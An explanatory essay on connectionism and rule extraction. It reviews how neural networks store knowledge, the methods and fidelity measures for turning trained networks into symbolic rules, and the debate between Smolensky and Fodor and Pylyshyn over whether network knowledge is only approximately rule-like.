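# Whether the Knowledge in Neural Networks Can Be Faithfully Written as Symbolic Rules

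## Networks, symbols and the demand for rules

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers among many simple elements, loosely modelled on nerve cells. It learns how to get from an input to an answer from examples, not from steps that someone has written out, and what it learns is stored as a long list of numbers. Connectionism, the research movement that uses such networks to model human thinking, revived in the mid-1980s. The revival brought a dispute over whether anyone could faithfully restate what a trained network has learned as rules in ordinary terms. The dispute matters to psychologists and philosophers, who want to know what kind of thing human knowledge is, and to people who use networks to classify patients or DNA and want to check the reasoning.

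### How a network computes and learns

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the standard description of a neural network. A network consists of units, each with a number called its activation. The connections between units each have a strength, or weight, which may be positive or negative. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The receiving unit adds up the influences on it and converts the sum into its own activation.

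The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives a numerical example. A unit with activation 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02 to its neighbour. If the neighbour has a threshold of 0.65, a total influence of 0.2 leaves it at 0 and one of 0.7 switches it to 1. Many networks replace the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, so that activation rises smoothly. Most units also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum of their inputs, which shifts the point at which they switch on.

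Input units receive the encoded problem and output units carry the answer. There may be hidden units between them. A network without hidden units cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "one or the other but not both". Adding one hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, with a strong negative weight to the output, lets the network compute this function. In this toy case, the hidden unit is easy to interpret as meaning "both".

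Training sets the weights. The simplest method, the delta rule, compares the output with the desired output for each example and corrects every weight a little:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the input unit

With a learning rate of 0.1, a desired output of 1, an actual output of 0.4 and an active input of 1, the weight increases by 0.06. Backpropagation, which revived connectionism in the 1980s, extends the correction to hidden units by calculating how much each contributed to the total error. The training examples contain only inputs and desired outputs, so they don't specify what a hidden unit should respond to. After training, the weights serve the same function as a program in a conventional computer, and connectionists usually regard them as the network's knowledge.

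### Local and distributed representation

How easily that knowledge can be put into words depends a good deal on how the network encodes things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two schemes. A local representation gives each item its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The table shows both schemes for four items over four units, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

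| Item | Local pattern | Distributed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| onion | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local column every unit has a name. In the distributed column the first two units happen to correspond to being an ape, but the third is on for chimpanzees and onions, and no everyday word covers both.

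The distributed scheme has the practical advantage of generalising, which Hinton and his co-authors illustrate with an example. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 0.1 to the weight from each active unit to an output unit for "likes onions". In the distributed scheme, the chimpanzee pattern's three units then send 0.3 more to that output. The gorilla pattern shares two of those units, so it sends 0.2 more, and the network has generalised to gorillas without any further step. In the local scheme, nothing changes for gorillas. The drawback of the distributed scheme is that each weight helps to store many facts, and nobody can point to the place where one of them is kept.

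Training tends to produce distributed representations even when nobody designs them in. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, came to distinguish consonants from vowels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it represented each category with a characteristic pattern across all its hidden units, and no single unit stood for "vowel".

### Symbolic rules and why people wanted them

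The older tradition in cognitive science and artificial intelligence worked with symbols from the start. In *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) describe its typical product, the production system, as a collection of if-then rules that operate on structured expressions in a working memory. For example, a rule might take any sentence of the form "p and q" and return "p", so that "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" becomes "Fred likes broccoli".

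A symbolic rule is a discrete statement whose terms have a stated meaning. It can be an if-then sentence, but it can also be a transition in an automaton (a machine with a finite number of states), such as "in state A, on reading a 1, go to state B". Another form, common in work on networks, is the n-of-m rule, which holds when at least n of its m conditions hold. For example, "two of A, B and C" is a majority vote among three conditions.

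Networks follow rules too, in a different sense, because they add up influences by an exact formula. But that formula is much the same in every network and refers to units and weights, never to tumours or votes, so it doesn't answer the question of what a particular network has learned.

In the early 1990s quite a few people were asking for the knowledge in neural networks to be written as rules. Networks were often more accurate than the readable alternatives, so choosing the more accurate classifier often meant choosing one that people could not read. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, compared networks with decision trees (branching series of questions) on medical records from a heart-disease data set. The networks classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly, while a tree that a standard program learned from the same records classified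 71.0% correctly. The networks were also more accurate on the other three tasks, two of them in genetics.

Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, lists several uses for rules. They would show what the "black box" had learned and make any scientific discovery in it explicit. The system could also use them to explain its later decisions, as could other programs, such as planners, for their own purposes. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, go further and warn that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

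Shavlik's stated goal was to produce a small, comprehensible symbolic version of the network without losing much accuracy, and he conceded that the field had no good measure of comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal questions, although they knew that some networks might need very large trees for a close match. This engineering standard is much weaker than the one a philosopher might set for a translation.

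### A network that predicts party membership

Even a very small network shows the difficulty. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer trained a network to predict whether members of the US House of Representatives were Democrats or Republicans from their records on 16 votes. The network has one input unit for each vote, all connected to a single output unit, and no hidden units. It correctly classified 95.7% of the members left out of training.

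All the network learned is 16 weights and a bias, and anyone with a calculator can use those 17 numbers to reproduce its predictions. But listing them hardly explains what the network has learned about Congress. A weight of, say, 1.3 on the MX missile vote means nothing by itself, because its effect on the answer depends on the other 15 weights and on the member's other votes.

Alexander and Mozer offer a rule instead. The one they extracted most often classifies a member as a Democrat if the member took a particular side on freezing physicians' fees, or took particular sides on at least five of six other votes: the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, the MX missile, immigration, cutbacks to the synthetic-fuels corporation, and education spending. A political scientist could argue with that rule. Their extracted rules averaged 95.9% accuracy on the left-out members, slightly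 better than the networks.

The rule loses information, though. It omits nine of the 16 votes and counts the six in the list equally. In the network, each vote acts as a soft constraint, a weighted preference that other preferences can override. Suppose a member falls one short on the list of six and took the wrong side on physicians' fees. The rule classifies this member as a Republican regardless of the other nine votes, while the network's classification may depend on them.

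### Three meanings of "faithful"

Whether the voting rule is faithful to the voting network depends on the standard used. The weakest standard is that they give the same outputs. Craven and Shavlik give the usual measure, fidelity, which is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the percentage on which an answer is correct, so the two measures can differ. On the voting problem, Alexander and Mozer report that their networks were wrong on 4.3% of left-out members and their rules on 4.1%. If the networks were also wrong about every member the rules got wrong, the two disagreed on only 0.2% of members. If they were never wrong about the same member, they disagreed on 8.4%. Fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 91.6% to 99.8%, and the near-identical accuracies do not show where in that range it falls.

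Craven and Shavlik measured it directly on the same voting data, after removing the vote on physicians' fees to make the task harder. Their decision trees agreed with their networks on 95.9% of test cases. Agreement was lower for promoters, stretches of DNA that mark where the reading of a gene begins. There the trees matched the correct answer slightly more often (87.6% of cases) than they matched the networks they came from (85.7%).

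We can also require a rule to use the same internal process as the network. The voting network multiplies and adds, for example, while the rule counts to five. Matching outputs cannot show that the two work alike, and Craven and Shavlik's method does not try to show it, since it only feeds the network inputs and records the outputs. Alexander and Mozer calculate what a unit's weights would be if it computed a given rule in its ideal form, and report how far the real weights are from that ideal. For networks trained on small logic puzzles, the gap was at most 2.2%. This is some evidence about the process, which fidelity scores do not provide, but the puzzles had neat logical solutions to begin with.

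The rule and the network may also differ on inputs that nobody has tried. Sixteen yes-or-no votes allow 65,536 possible records. The data set's 435 members cover less than 1% of these, and they are an unrepresentative sample because most politicians vote with their party. Mixed records, where the rule and the network are most likely to give different answers, are rare. For a network this small, it is easy to run all 65,536 records through both and compare the answers. If every answer matched, the rule would be an exact description over that set of inputs, though the question about inner process would remain open. The promoter networks read strands of 57 bases, which allow about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs. That is too many to test, so any claim about the untried ones has to rest on a sample or on a mathematical argument about the weights.

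### The question and four answers to it

Besides being small, the voting network is easy to write as a rule because each input is a named vote and there are no hidden units, so the votes can serve as the rule's terms. Most early extraction methods turned each unit into its own rule. Thrun objected in 1995 that this works best when units have few connections and are either fully on or fully off, and that networks trained by backpropagation need not have such units. When the hidden units carry distributed patterns, whoever writes the rules must first find something for the terms to refer to. The question is whether the resulting rules can be faithful, and in which of the three senses.

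Smolensky argues that rules stated in everyday concepts only approximate the intuitive knowledge in such a network, and that only an account in terms of unit activities and weights is complete and precise. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue that thinking requires symbols with internal structure and operations that respond to that structure, which means that any network that thinks must use exact rules. Horgan and Tienson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up as representations without rules, accept that networks represent things but deny that strict rules govern the representations. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, take the practical position that rules can be extracted, and report some from molecular biology that closely match the accuracy of the networks they came from.

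These answers conflict less directly than they seem to. The first three concern human thought and the networks that model it, while Towell and Shavlik were writing about trained classifiers. A rule that predicts party membership with 95.9% accuracy does not contradict Smolensky, because the voting network was not a model of human intuition and he would expect a good approximation anyway. His hypothesis also gives biologists no reason to reject a rule that works.

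## Smolensky's view that rules describe networks only approximately

Smolensky builds his 1988 article on the difference between a beginner in physics, who works through taught rules one at a time, and an expert, who often just sees the answer. He calls whatever follows explicit instructions the conscious rule interpreter. The intuitive processor handles everything else, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of skilled problem solvers and game players. Smolensky claims that rules describe the intuitive processor only approximately.

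### Why intuition might not consist of rules

Rules in words are good for sharing knowledge. Science and law need statements that many people can look up and apply with the same result, even with little experience of the subject. Other people, by contrast, can't inspect an expert's know-how, which takes years to build up and sometimes fails. Smolensky infers that the best way to write down knowledge for a community need not be the best way to describe what is in one expert's head.

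The inference removes a reason to expect rules in intuition, but it doesn't show that there are none, and Smolensky didn't claim that it did. He wrote that he was formulating a position, not arguing for its scientific merit, that a substantial test was probably at least a decade away, and that it was far from clear whether networks had the power to perform high-level cognitive tasks.

Smolensky rejects the hypothesis of unconscious rule interpretation, number 4 in the article's list. Its first half, 4a, is that intuition works by carrying out language-like rules one after another. Its second half, 4b, is that the symbols in those rules refer to essentially the same concepts people use when they think consciously about the task. On this view, a physics expert runs a faster, compiled version of the beginner's rules without noticing. Philosophers still summarize the classical position with 4b,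 as *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) does.

Smolensky reports that connectionists had three main complaints about hypothesis 4. Programs built on it seemed too brittle to model real expertise, writing expert knowledge as rules looked impractical in areas such as common sense, and researchers had learned little about the brain from the hypothesis. These complaints concern what the research had achieved so far, and a better rule-based program could resolve the first two.

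### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky's alternative, hypothesis 8, has three parts. Under hypothesis 8a, a list of numbers, one for each unit, precisely defines the state of the intuitive processor at any moment. A differential equation determines the rate at which each number changes. The weights are constants in that equation, and they are the processor's knowledge. On this account, intuition is more like the solar system, with its positions and forces, than like a list of instructions.

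So far, each unit could still stand for a word, but Smolensky thinks such a network would be too weak to answer questions or judge grammar. A symbolic program can use symbols with simple meanings because it can manipulate them in almost any way. Since a network can only do simple arithmetic on its activations, their meanings have to be more complicated. Smolensky therefore proposes in hypothesis 8b that human intuition uses distributed representation, in which a complex pattern of activity over many units represents each concept that people consciously use. The activity of a single unit is a subsymbol. In one network that handled English verbs, for example, a subsymbol might stand for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness" rather than for a word such as "go".

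Hypothesis 8c is about descriptions that are complete, formal and precise. Smolensky concludes that, for the intuitive processor, such descriptions are "generally tractable" only in terms of units (the subconceptual level), and not in terms of everyday concepts (the conceptual level).

The step from 8b to 8c depends on what the equation covers. It specifies how units affect each other, but not how the pattern for coffee affects the pattern for cup. Smolensky says that the effect of one pattern on another can usually be worked out only approximately. To see why, suppose the coffee pattern and the cup pattern each send 0.4 to some unit. In a linear network, where a unit's activation equals its total input, the unit responds to both together with 0.8, the sum of its separate responses. For such networks, it is easy to prove that patterns obey exact laws of the same form as the laws for units.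 But if the unit has a threshold of 0.65, either pattern alone leaves it at 0, and both together switch it to 1. An exact law about the coffee pattern would then have to take into account whatever other patterns are present.

Linear networks can't compute much, so the interesting ones are nonlinear. Smolensky adds that most nonlinear networks still sum their inputs linearly before applying a threshold or an S-shaped curve, and that the laws for patterns therefore hold approximately.

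### Complete, formal and precise

Smolensky expects conceptual descriptions of intuition to be incomplete, informal or imprecise, but not necessarily all three. A description is incomplete if it covers only some aspects of the processing, informal if it describes complex behaviour in qualitative terms that nobody could calculate with, and imprecise if it holds only approximately or under idealised conditions. The rule for predicting party membership from votes, for instance, is formal and gives an answer for every possible record, but it is imprecise wherever its answer differs from the network's.

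The other two qualifiers in 8c are "generally", which allows exceptions such as the linear networks, and "tractable", which means manageable in practice. "Tractable" became important when Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields attacked the hypothesis in a commentary printed with the article. They pointed out that anyone with the exact equation for the units, and a fixed table of which patterns stand for which concepts, can calculate what happens at the level of concepts as accurately as they like, given enough time. In their view, Smolensky had treated a limit on computing resources as a matter of principle.

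Smolensky replied that Dietrich and Fields had ignored the word "tractable". He did not dispute that a complete, formal and precise conceptual description exists in principle, but asked whether one exists in a form that scientists can use to build models, make predictions and give explanations. This reply makes his claim easier to defend but also weaker. In his one-sentence summary of hypothesis 8, he drops both qualifiers and writes that the intuitive processor "does not admit" such a description. Dietrich and Fields have a good case against that sentence. The qualified version survives, but better mathematics or faster computers could overturn it for a particular network.

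Smolensky's second answer would hold even with faster computers. Dietrich and Fields assumed that a fixed table maps patterns to concepts, but Smolensky denies that the correspondence is precise enough to give one. He bases this on the coffee example described below.

Dietrich and Fields also asked why the same argument doesn't apply one level down, so that descriptions in terms of units would only approximate descriptions in terms of nerve cells. Smolensky had already accepted this for the brain in his summary of how precisely each system can be described at each level.

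| Level of description | Brain | Network model | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, intuition | left open | rough approximation | exact |
| Conceptual, conscious rule-following | left open | good approximation | exact |
| Subconceptual | good approximation | exact | – |
| Neural | exact | – | – |

Smolensky even allowed that the "good approximation" in the brain column might turn out to be rough. The claim in 8a that a list of unit activities precisely defines the state of the intuitive processor is therefore strictly true of the model, but for a person it is a hope about how close the model will come.

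The table also separates intuition from conscious rule-following. Smolensky sketches how a network could follow rules. The network would store a sentence such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the condition comes up, part of the pattern is present, and the network fills in the rest, just as network memories recover a whole item from a fragment. It then carries out the action the sentence names. A description in terms of rules fits this process well because the pattern must stay stable throughout and the network recalls only one rule at a time.

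Meanwhile, ordinary learning builds direct connections from the problem to the answer. After enough practice, these connections produce the answer before the first rule comes to mind. Rules can therefore describe a person's performance well at first and less well as the person improves. The system was still only a design when Smolensky wrote the article, and he said that nobody yet knew how to make a network interpret verbal instructions in this way.

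### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

The coffee example came from an opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn. At the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, he suggested finding the part of a network's activity that stands for coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky works through this subtraction with an imagined set of features, which are cruder than real subsymbols would be but enough to make the point.

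The table below shows the subtraction, with 1 marking an active feature. Smolensky lists the features for the cup. The last column and the two bottom rows were added to illustrate the same subtraction for a can of ground coffee.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference (cup) | Difference (can) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
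| brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brown grounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| brown grounds touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the cup from the representation of a cup with coffee leaves something recognisable as coffee, but it is coffee as it is in a cup. Subtracting the can from a can with coffee leaves a different pattern that shares only the smell with the first. Smolensky also mentions a tree with coffee and a man with coffee, which would give two more patterns. There is no reason to treat any of the four as the real representation of coffee.

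Smolensky concludes that the pattern can be divided into a coffee part and a cup part only approximately, because a feature such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the combination. He also concludes that the coffee part depends on its context. In a symbolic expression, the word "coffee" is the same wherever it occurs, and its context consists of the other symbols around it. In a network, the context is inside the symbol, because changing the surroundings changes the subsymbols that make it up.

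A rule about coffee would be inexact because a symbolic rule needs a term that picks out the same thing each time. The network instead has a family of overlapping patterns for coffee, which it treats similarly because of what they share. Smolensky says this similarity plays almost the same role in a network as a symbol's strict identity does in a program. A rule that treats the patterns as identical will therefore usually work, but it will fail where their differences matter.

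The example is weakened by the fact that Smolensky chose the features himself. If he had included a feature that was on whenever coffee was present in any form, it would have remained after each subtraction, and an exact rule could have referred to it. He concedes something close to this in a reply to Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, where he says that nothing in connectionism prevents part of a pattern from serving as a unique identifier for an item, and that such identifiers are generally important to have. Only looking inside trained networks can settle whether they contain such identifiers for everyday concepts.

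### Whether smaller concepts would do

Someone who accepts the coffee example might still hope for exact rules in a finer vocabulary, with terms like "hot liquid" in place of "coffee". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus at first thought Smolensky was offering just that, and were dismayed. They had hoped he would challenge the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, but he seemed to be proposing a second set of smaller symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had read the article the same way.

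On a second reading, the brothers changed their minds because of the remark that subsymbols themselves change with context. Their commentary explains how a unit can mean something without standing for a small, fixed property. A hidden unit at a certain level of activity represents the set of all inputs that produce that level. It would stand for a context-free feature only if some part of the input fixed its activity regardless of the rest, and nothing guarantees that.

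Smolensky agreed, and added that when training leaves a network to form its own hidden representations, these usually depend on context much more than the features in the coffee example do. In reply to another commentator, the philosopher William Lycan, he described a trade-off between the two levels. Units have clean processes but messy meanings, and the reverse is true of patterns over many units.

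A rule can still describe a unit whose meaning depends on context. For example, a hidden unit with a threshold of 0.65 might receive 0.4 from each of three inputs when that input is on. The unit comes on when at least two inputs are on, which is true of four of the eight possible input combinations. No single input determines what the unit does, so by the brothers' test none of the three is a context-free feature for it. Yet "at least two of the three" describes its behavior perfectly. Context-dependence therefore rules out the simplest kind of translation, which names one property for each unit, but leaves open a longer description that lists the contexts. The remaining question is how long that description would have to be.

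### Soft constraints

Even if every term had a fixed meaning, the statements connecting them would not behave like ordinary rules. Smolensky treats each connection in a network as a soft constraint, like each vote in the party-membership network. When unit A is active, a positive weight from A to unit B favours B being active, and a negative weight favours B being inactive.

Given the hard rule "if p then q" and p, anyone can conclude q without looking at the other rules in the system. Soft constraints, by contrast, have consequences only in combination. Suppose unit A sends 0.7 to unit B, whose threshold is 0.65. If nothing else is active, B comes on. If unit C then becomes active and sends B −0.3, the total drops to 0.4 and B goes off, although the connection from A hasn't changed. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because adding information can cancel a conclusion that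 was correct before.

Smolensky granted that programmers can build soft preferences and nonmonotonic reasoning into symbolic programs too. In his view, though, symbolic programs need extra mechanisms for this, whereas a network works that way from the start. His harder problem was explaining why a system made entirely of soft constraints would ever appear to follow hard rules.

### A circuit that obeys Ohm's law under ideal conditions

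The best worked example is a model of expert intuition about electricity that Mary Riley and Smolensky built in the mid-1980s. It answers questions about one simple circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a particular resistance increases. The designers put the expertise in by hand, so the model provides no evidence about learning.

The network has two kinds of unit. Feature units represent the state of the circuit, including whether the current, voltages and resistances have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each knowledge atom corresponds to a combination of features that the laws of physics allow. For example, under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance. Each of these three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them, such as "current down, resistance unchanged, voltage down". The model's knowledge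 of Ohm's law is spread over the atoms for the allowed combinations, and the model contains no formula for the law.

Connections run both ways between atoms and features. An active atom pushes its features towards the values in its combination, and features with those values push the atom to become active. The question fixes some of the features, and the network has to find values for the rest.

It does so by looking for a state with high harmony. Harmony is a number that measures how well a complete set of answers fits the question and the soft constraints in the connections. One can picture it as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible state of the network. The units change at random, with a bias towards greater harmony, and a quantity called the computational temperature controls how random they are. Once the network has settled at a given temperature, the chance of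 finding it in a particular state follows a simple law:

probability of a state ∝ exp(harmony ÷ temperature)

Suppose there are only two states, with harmony 2 and harmony 1. At temperature 1 their weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the better state has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or about 0.73. At temperature 10 its probability is only 0.52, which is close to even. At temperature 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely as the other state, with a probability of 0.99995. The network therefore starts at a high temperature, where it can leave poor states, and cools towards zero, where it almost always stays in the best one. It has to cool slowly because it can get stuck in a worse state if it cools too quickly.

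For a well-posed question, exactly one of the highest peaks in the landscape is consistent with the information given in the question, and that peak satisfies all the laws of the circuit. Smolensky reports that the network will provably reach this peak if given unlimited time. Under these conditions, the network's answers always obey Ohm's law, and an observer might think that the law was written down inside the network.

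Under other conditions, the network no longer appears to follow rules. If it has less time, it is more likely to stop at a wrong answer. If the question leaves out too much, several answers fit equally well and the network settles on one of them. The question may also contradict itself, for example by stating that the current and the resistance both rose while the voltage fell. Standard logic lets you derive anything from contradictory premises, but the network finds the state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if that state violates Ohm's law.

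Smolensky describes this with two terms from linguistics. Competence is what a system would do under ideal conditions, and performance is what it actually does. Hard rules describe the circuit model's competence, and the softer mathematics of harmony describes its performance. In notes attached to a draft, McCarthy (1987), *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, doubted that this was the linguists' distinction. He thought Smolensky was describing performance at two levels. His objection has some merit, because linguists use competence to mean a speaker's knowledge of the language, whereas Smolensky defines it as the relation between a system's inputs and its final outputs, which concerns behaviour.

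The rules also describe part of how the network reaches an answer. Its units change their values hundreds of times while it works on a question, and from time to time a group of them settles on part of the solution. Smolensky calls these events macrodecisions. They happen in essentially the same order as the steps of a program that applies the laws of circuits one by one. However, each macrodecision consists of many small changes that the rules don't describe.

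The circuit model is uneven evidence for hypothesis 8. It shows convincingly how soft constraints can add up to behaviour that looks governed by hard ones. But as Dan Lloyd observed in another commentary, its units have plain meanings, such as "the current went up", whereas hypothesis 8b says that units in the intuitive processor do not. Rules describe the circuit model only approximately because of limited time and badly posed questions, not because its units lack meanings that people can name.

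### Newtonian rules in a quantum system

Smolensky compares the relation between rules and networks to the one between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the movements of everyday objects very well, although according to quantum theory, matter doesn't strictly obey them. Some readers thought he was belittling rules. He answered that he had meant the opposite, and had picked Newtonian mechanics because it is scientifically solid and physicists can't do without it.

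He contrasts this relation with the one between a computer program and the machine that runs it. A program written in the language Lisp is an exact description of what the machine does, at a higher level. Engineers can ignore the electronics as long as nothing breaks. He calls this relation implementation. Newtonian and quantum mechanics are related by what he calls refinement, where the higher-level laws hold approximately, within limits, and the lower-level theory explains why they do. (A digital computer can also simulate a network exactly, but the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights, so it supplies no rules in everyday concepts.)

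In physics the approximation becomes exact in certain limits, such as when masses grow without bound or speeds fall to zero. Smolensky lists similar limits for networks. Rules should fit better as a network gets more units or stronger connections, more time to settle or learn, and less overlap between the patterns stored in its memory. He therefore calls his position "limitivist". It lies between the view that rules have no place in the science of the mind and the view that networks merely implement exact rules.

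In a reply to David Touretzky, who had raised the example of a thermostat that bounces, Smolensky explains what a useful approximation would involve. The rule is that a thermostat switches when the temperature crosses the set point, but the bouncing obscures this rule for a moment after each crossing. Smolensky would write equations for the bouncing, derive the rule from them as an approximation, and calculate how long the disturbance lasts. He would also work out when the rule fails altogether, such as when the temperature swings too fast for the device to settle.

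The theory should show where a rule is wrong and by how much, not just that it is roughly right. The circuit model meets part of this demand, because it provably obeys the rules in the limit of unlimited time. In 1988, nobody had such a derivation for language or common sense, and the comparison with physics was a programme for finding one.

### Bathrooms without a rule for bathrooms

Schemata, like rules, are a kind of conceptual description. Psychologists had proposed that people use these packages of information about typical situations to fill in what they haven't been told. Smolensky, working with David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, looked for schemata in a network that represented rooms. They asked people to describe imagined rooms with a list of 40 features, such as having a window or containing a toilet. The network had one unit for each feature, and they calculated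 its weights from the statistics of the answers.

Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network inferred that the room also contained a coffee pot and a coffee cup, but no computer or fireplace. The network has no unit for "kitchen", "office" or "bathroom", but its harmony landscape has a peak for each kind of room that people had described. A typical bathroom is at one of these peaks, and a bathroom without a bathtub is distinctly lower.

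Near the bathroom peak, the slope of the landscape guides the network's inferences much as a bathroom schema would. It supplies default values for anything the question left out, and it captures dependencies between features that are awkward to write into an explicit schema. Smolensky concludes that the network behaves as though it had a schema for bathrooms, although there isn't one at the level of units. He says such descriptions might be called merely metaphorical, but he still finds them useful for understanding a complicated system. In terms of 8c, the schema description falls short mainly because it is informal.

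The room network is closer to hypothesis 8b than the circuit model is, because it represents "bathroom" as a pattern over many units. But the network's units still stand for everyday concepts like "oven". So neither of Smolensky's main worked examples tests the case that matters most for writing rules, in which the units themselves have no everyday meaning.

### What the room network could not represent

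McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the idea of a subsymbolic level was plausible enough to explore, though his own work pursued the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. He objected that each feature in the room network describes a single room. A butler's pantry is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room, which a list of its contents doesn't capture. The designers might have to replace the whole network to make it recognise one. McCarthy wanted representations that were "elaboration tolerant", meaning that people could extend them to cover new matters without starting again. Sentences and rules have this property because people can usually add more of them.

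Smolensky conceded most of this. He wrote that networks of the time had barely enough representational power for their tasks, and that a slightly harder task meant scrapping the model. But he denied that the limitation was permanent. Units can represent a role combined with whatever fills it, and a network could then learn about whole arrangements of rooms. He was developing this approach mathematically in other work.

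McCarthy's published commentary added a second case, which bears more directly on rules. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, stores its knowledge of pronunciation in about 20,000 weights. An English reader who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound and X for "sh" in Chinese names can use this at once when reading aloud. It is hard to believe that the reader has instantly readjusted thousands of connections.

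Smolensky answered by distinguishing intuition from conscious rules. The new rules go into the conscious rule interpreter, and the connections for ordinary pronunciation stay the same. When a name begins with Q, the intuitive processor fails to settle quickly on a pronunciation, which gives the slower rule interpreter time to act. With practice, the intuitive connections gradually take over.

This account makes predictions that psychologists could test. At first, readers should be aware of using the rule, take measurably longer to read the Chinese names, and do worse if something else occupies their attention. They should also make many more mistakes if the new rule concerns letters that are easy to pronounce in English, such as reading T as D, because they would then pronounce the letters intuitively before they could apply the rule.

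Storing a rule after hearing it once still requires changing many connections at once, now in the rule interpreter. Smolensky suggested that a network already tuned to a language might turn any well-formed sentence into a stable memory after one exposure, but admitted that nobody knew whether this could be made to work.

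## The views that exact rules must exist and that there are none

Several commentators on Smolensky's article left no room for his middle position because they assumed that a network either merely implements exact symbolic rules or doesn't use symbols at all. Hanson read the article as a defense of the first view, and Touretzky read it as a defense of the second. Smolensky called this assumption the extremist fallacy, but there were serious arguments for both views. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended exact rules, Horgan and Tienson denied that there are any, and the philosopher Stephen Stich suggested that symbols might have to be abandoned too.

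### Why thought seems to need symbols with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of the mind classical if it makes two claims. The first is that mental representations have constituents (parts with their own meanings), and that the meaning of the whole depends on these parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes respond to the arrangement. For example, the rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" works equally well whether P is a single letter or a long expression.

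They illustrate what networks lack with two simple machines that can both reason from "A and B" to "A". One is a network in which a node for "A and B" switches on a node for "A". The other writes expressions on a tape and has a rule for getting from any expression of the form "P and Q" to "P". On the tape, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A". The network's node for "A and B" has no part that means A. The node's label contains the letter, but labels only help human readers, and changing them would not affect how the network runs. The network would also need a new connection to get from "C and D" to "C", which the tape machine can already do with the same rule.

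Fodor and Pylyshyn's view requires exact rules in the sense that an operation must apply to every representation of the right form. They don't insist that people have the rules of thought written down in their heads, because a classical machine can have its rules built into its hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because they could memorise one phrase without learning another.

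The second premise is that thought is systematic too. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals without language. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admit this is an empirical question, but say they are prepared to bet on the answer.

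The third premise is that constituents are the only available explanation of systematicity. Suppose English allows the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and a speaker who has mastered the grammar can understand all four. The words also have to mean roughly the same thing in each sentence, which is why knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help with the idiom "kicked the bucket". If sentences had no parts, understanding one of the four would no more help a speaker understand another than knowing the word "rabbit" helps with the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts and conclude that thoughts have constituents too.

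The conclusion is a dilemma for connectionists. If a network has constituents and operations that respond to them, it implements a classical symbol system, and psychologists can go on studying the symbols while using the network to explain how the brain runs them. If it has no constituents, it leaves systematicity unexplained and fails as a model of thought.

An older argument for the same conclusion started from the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject this claim by pointing to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Systematicity is a safer starting point because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

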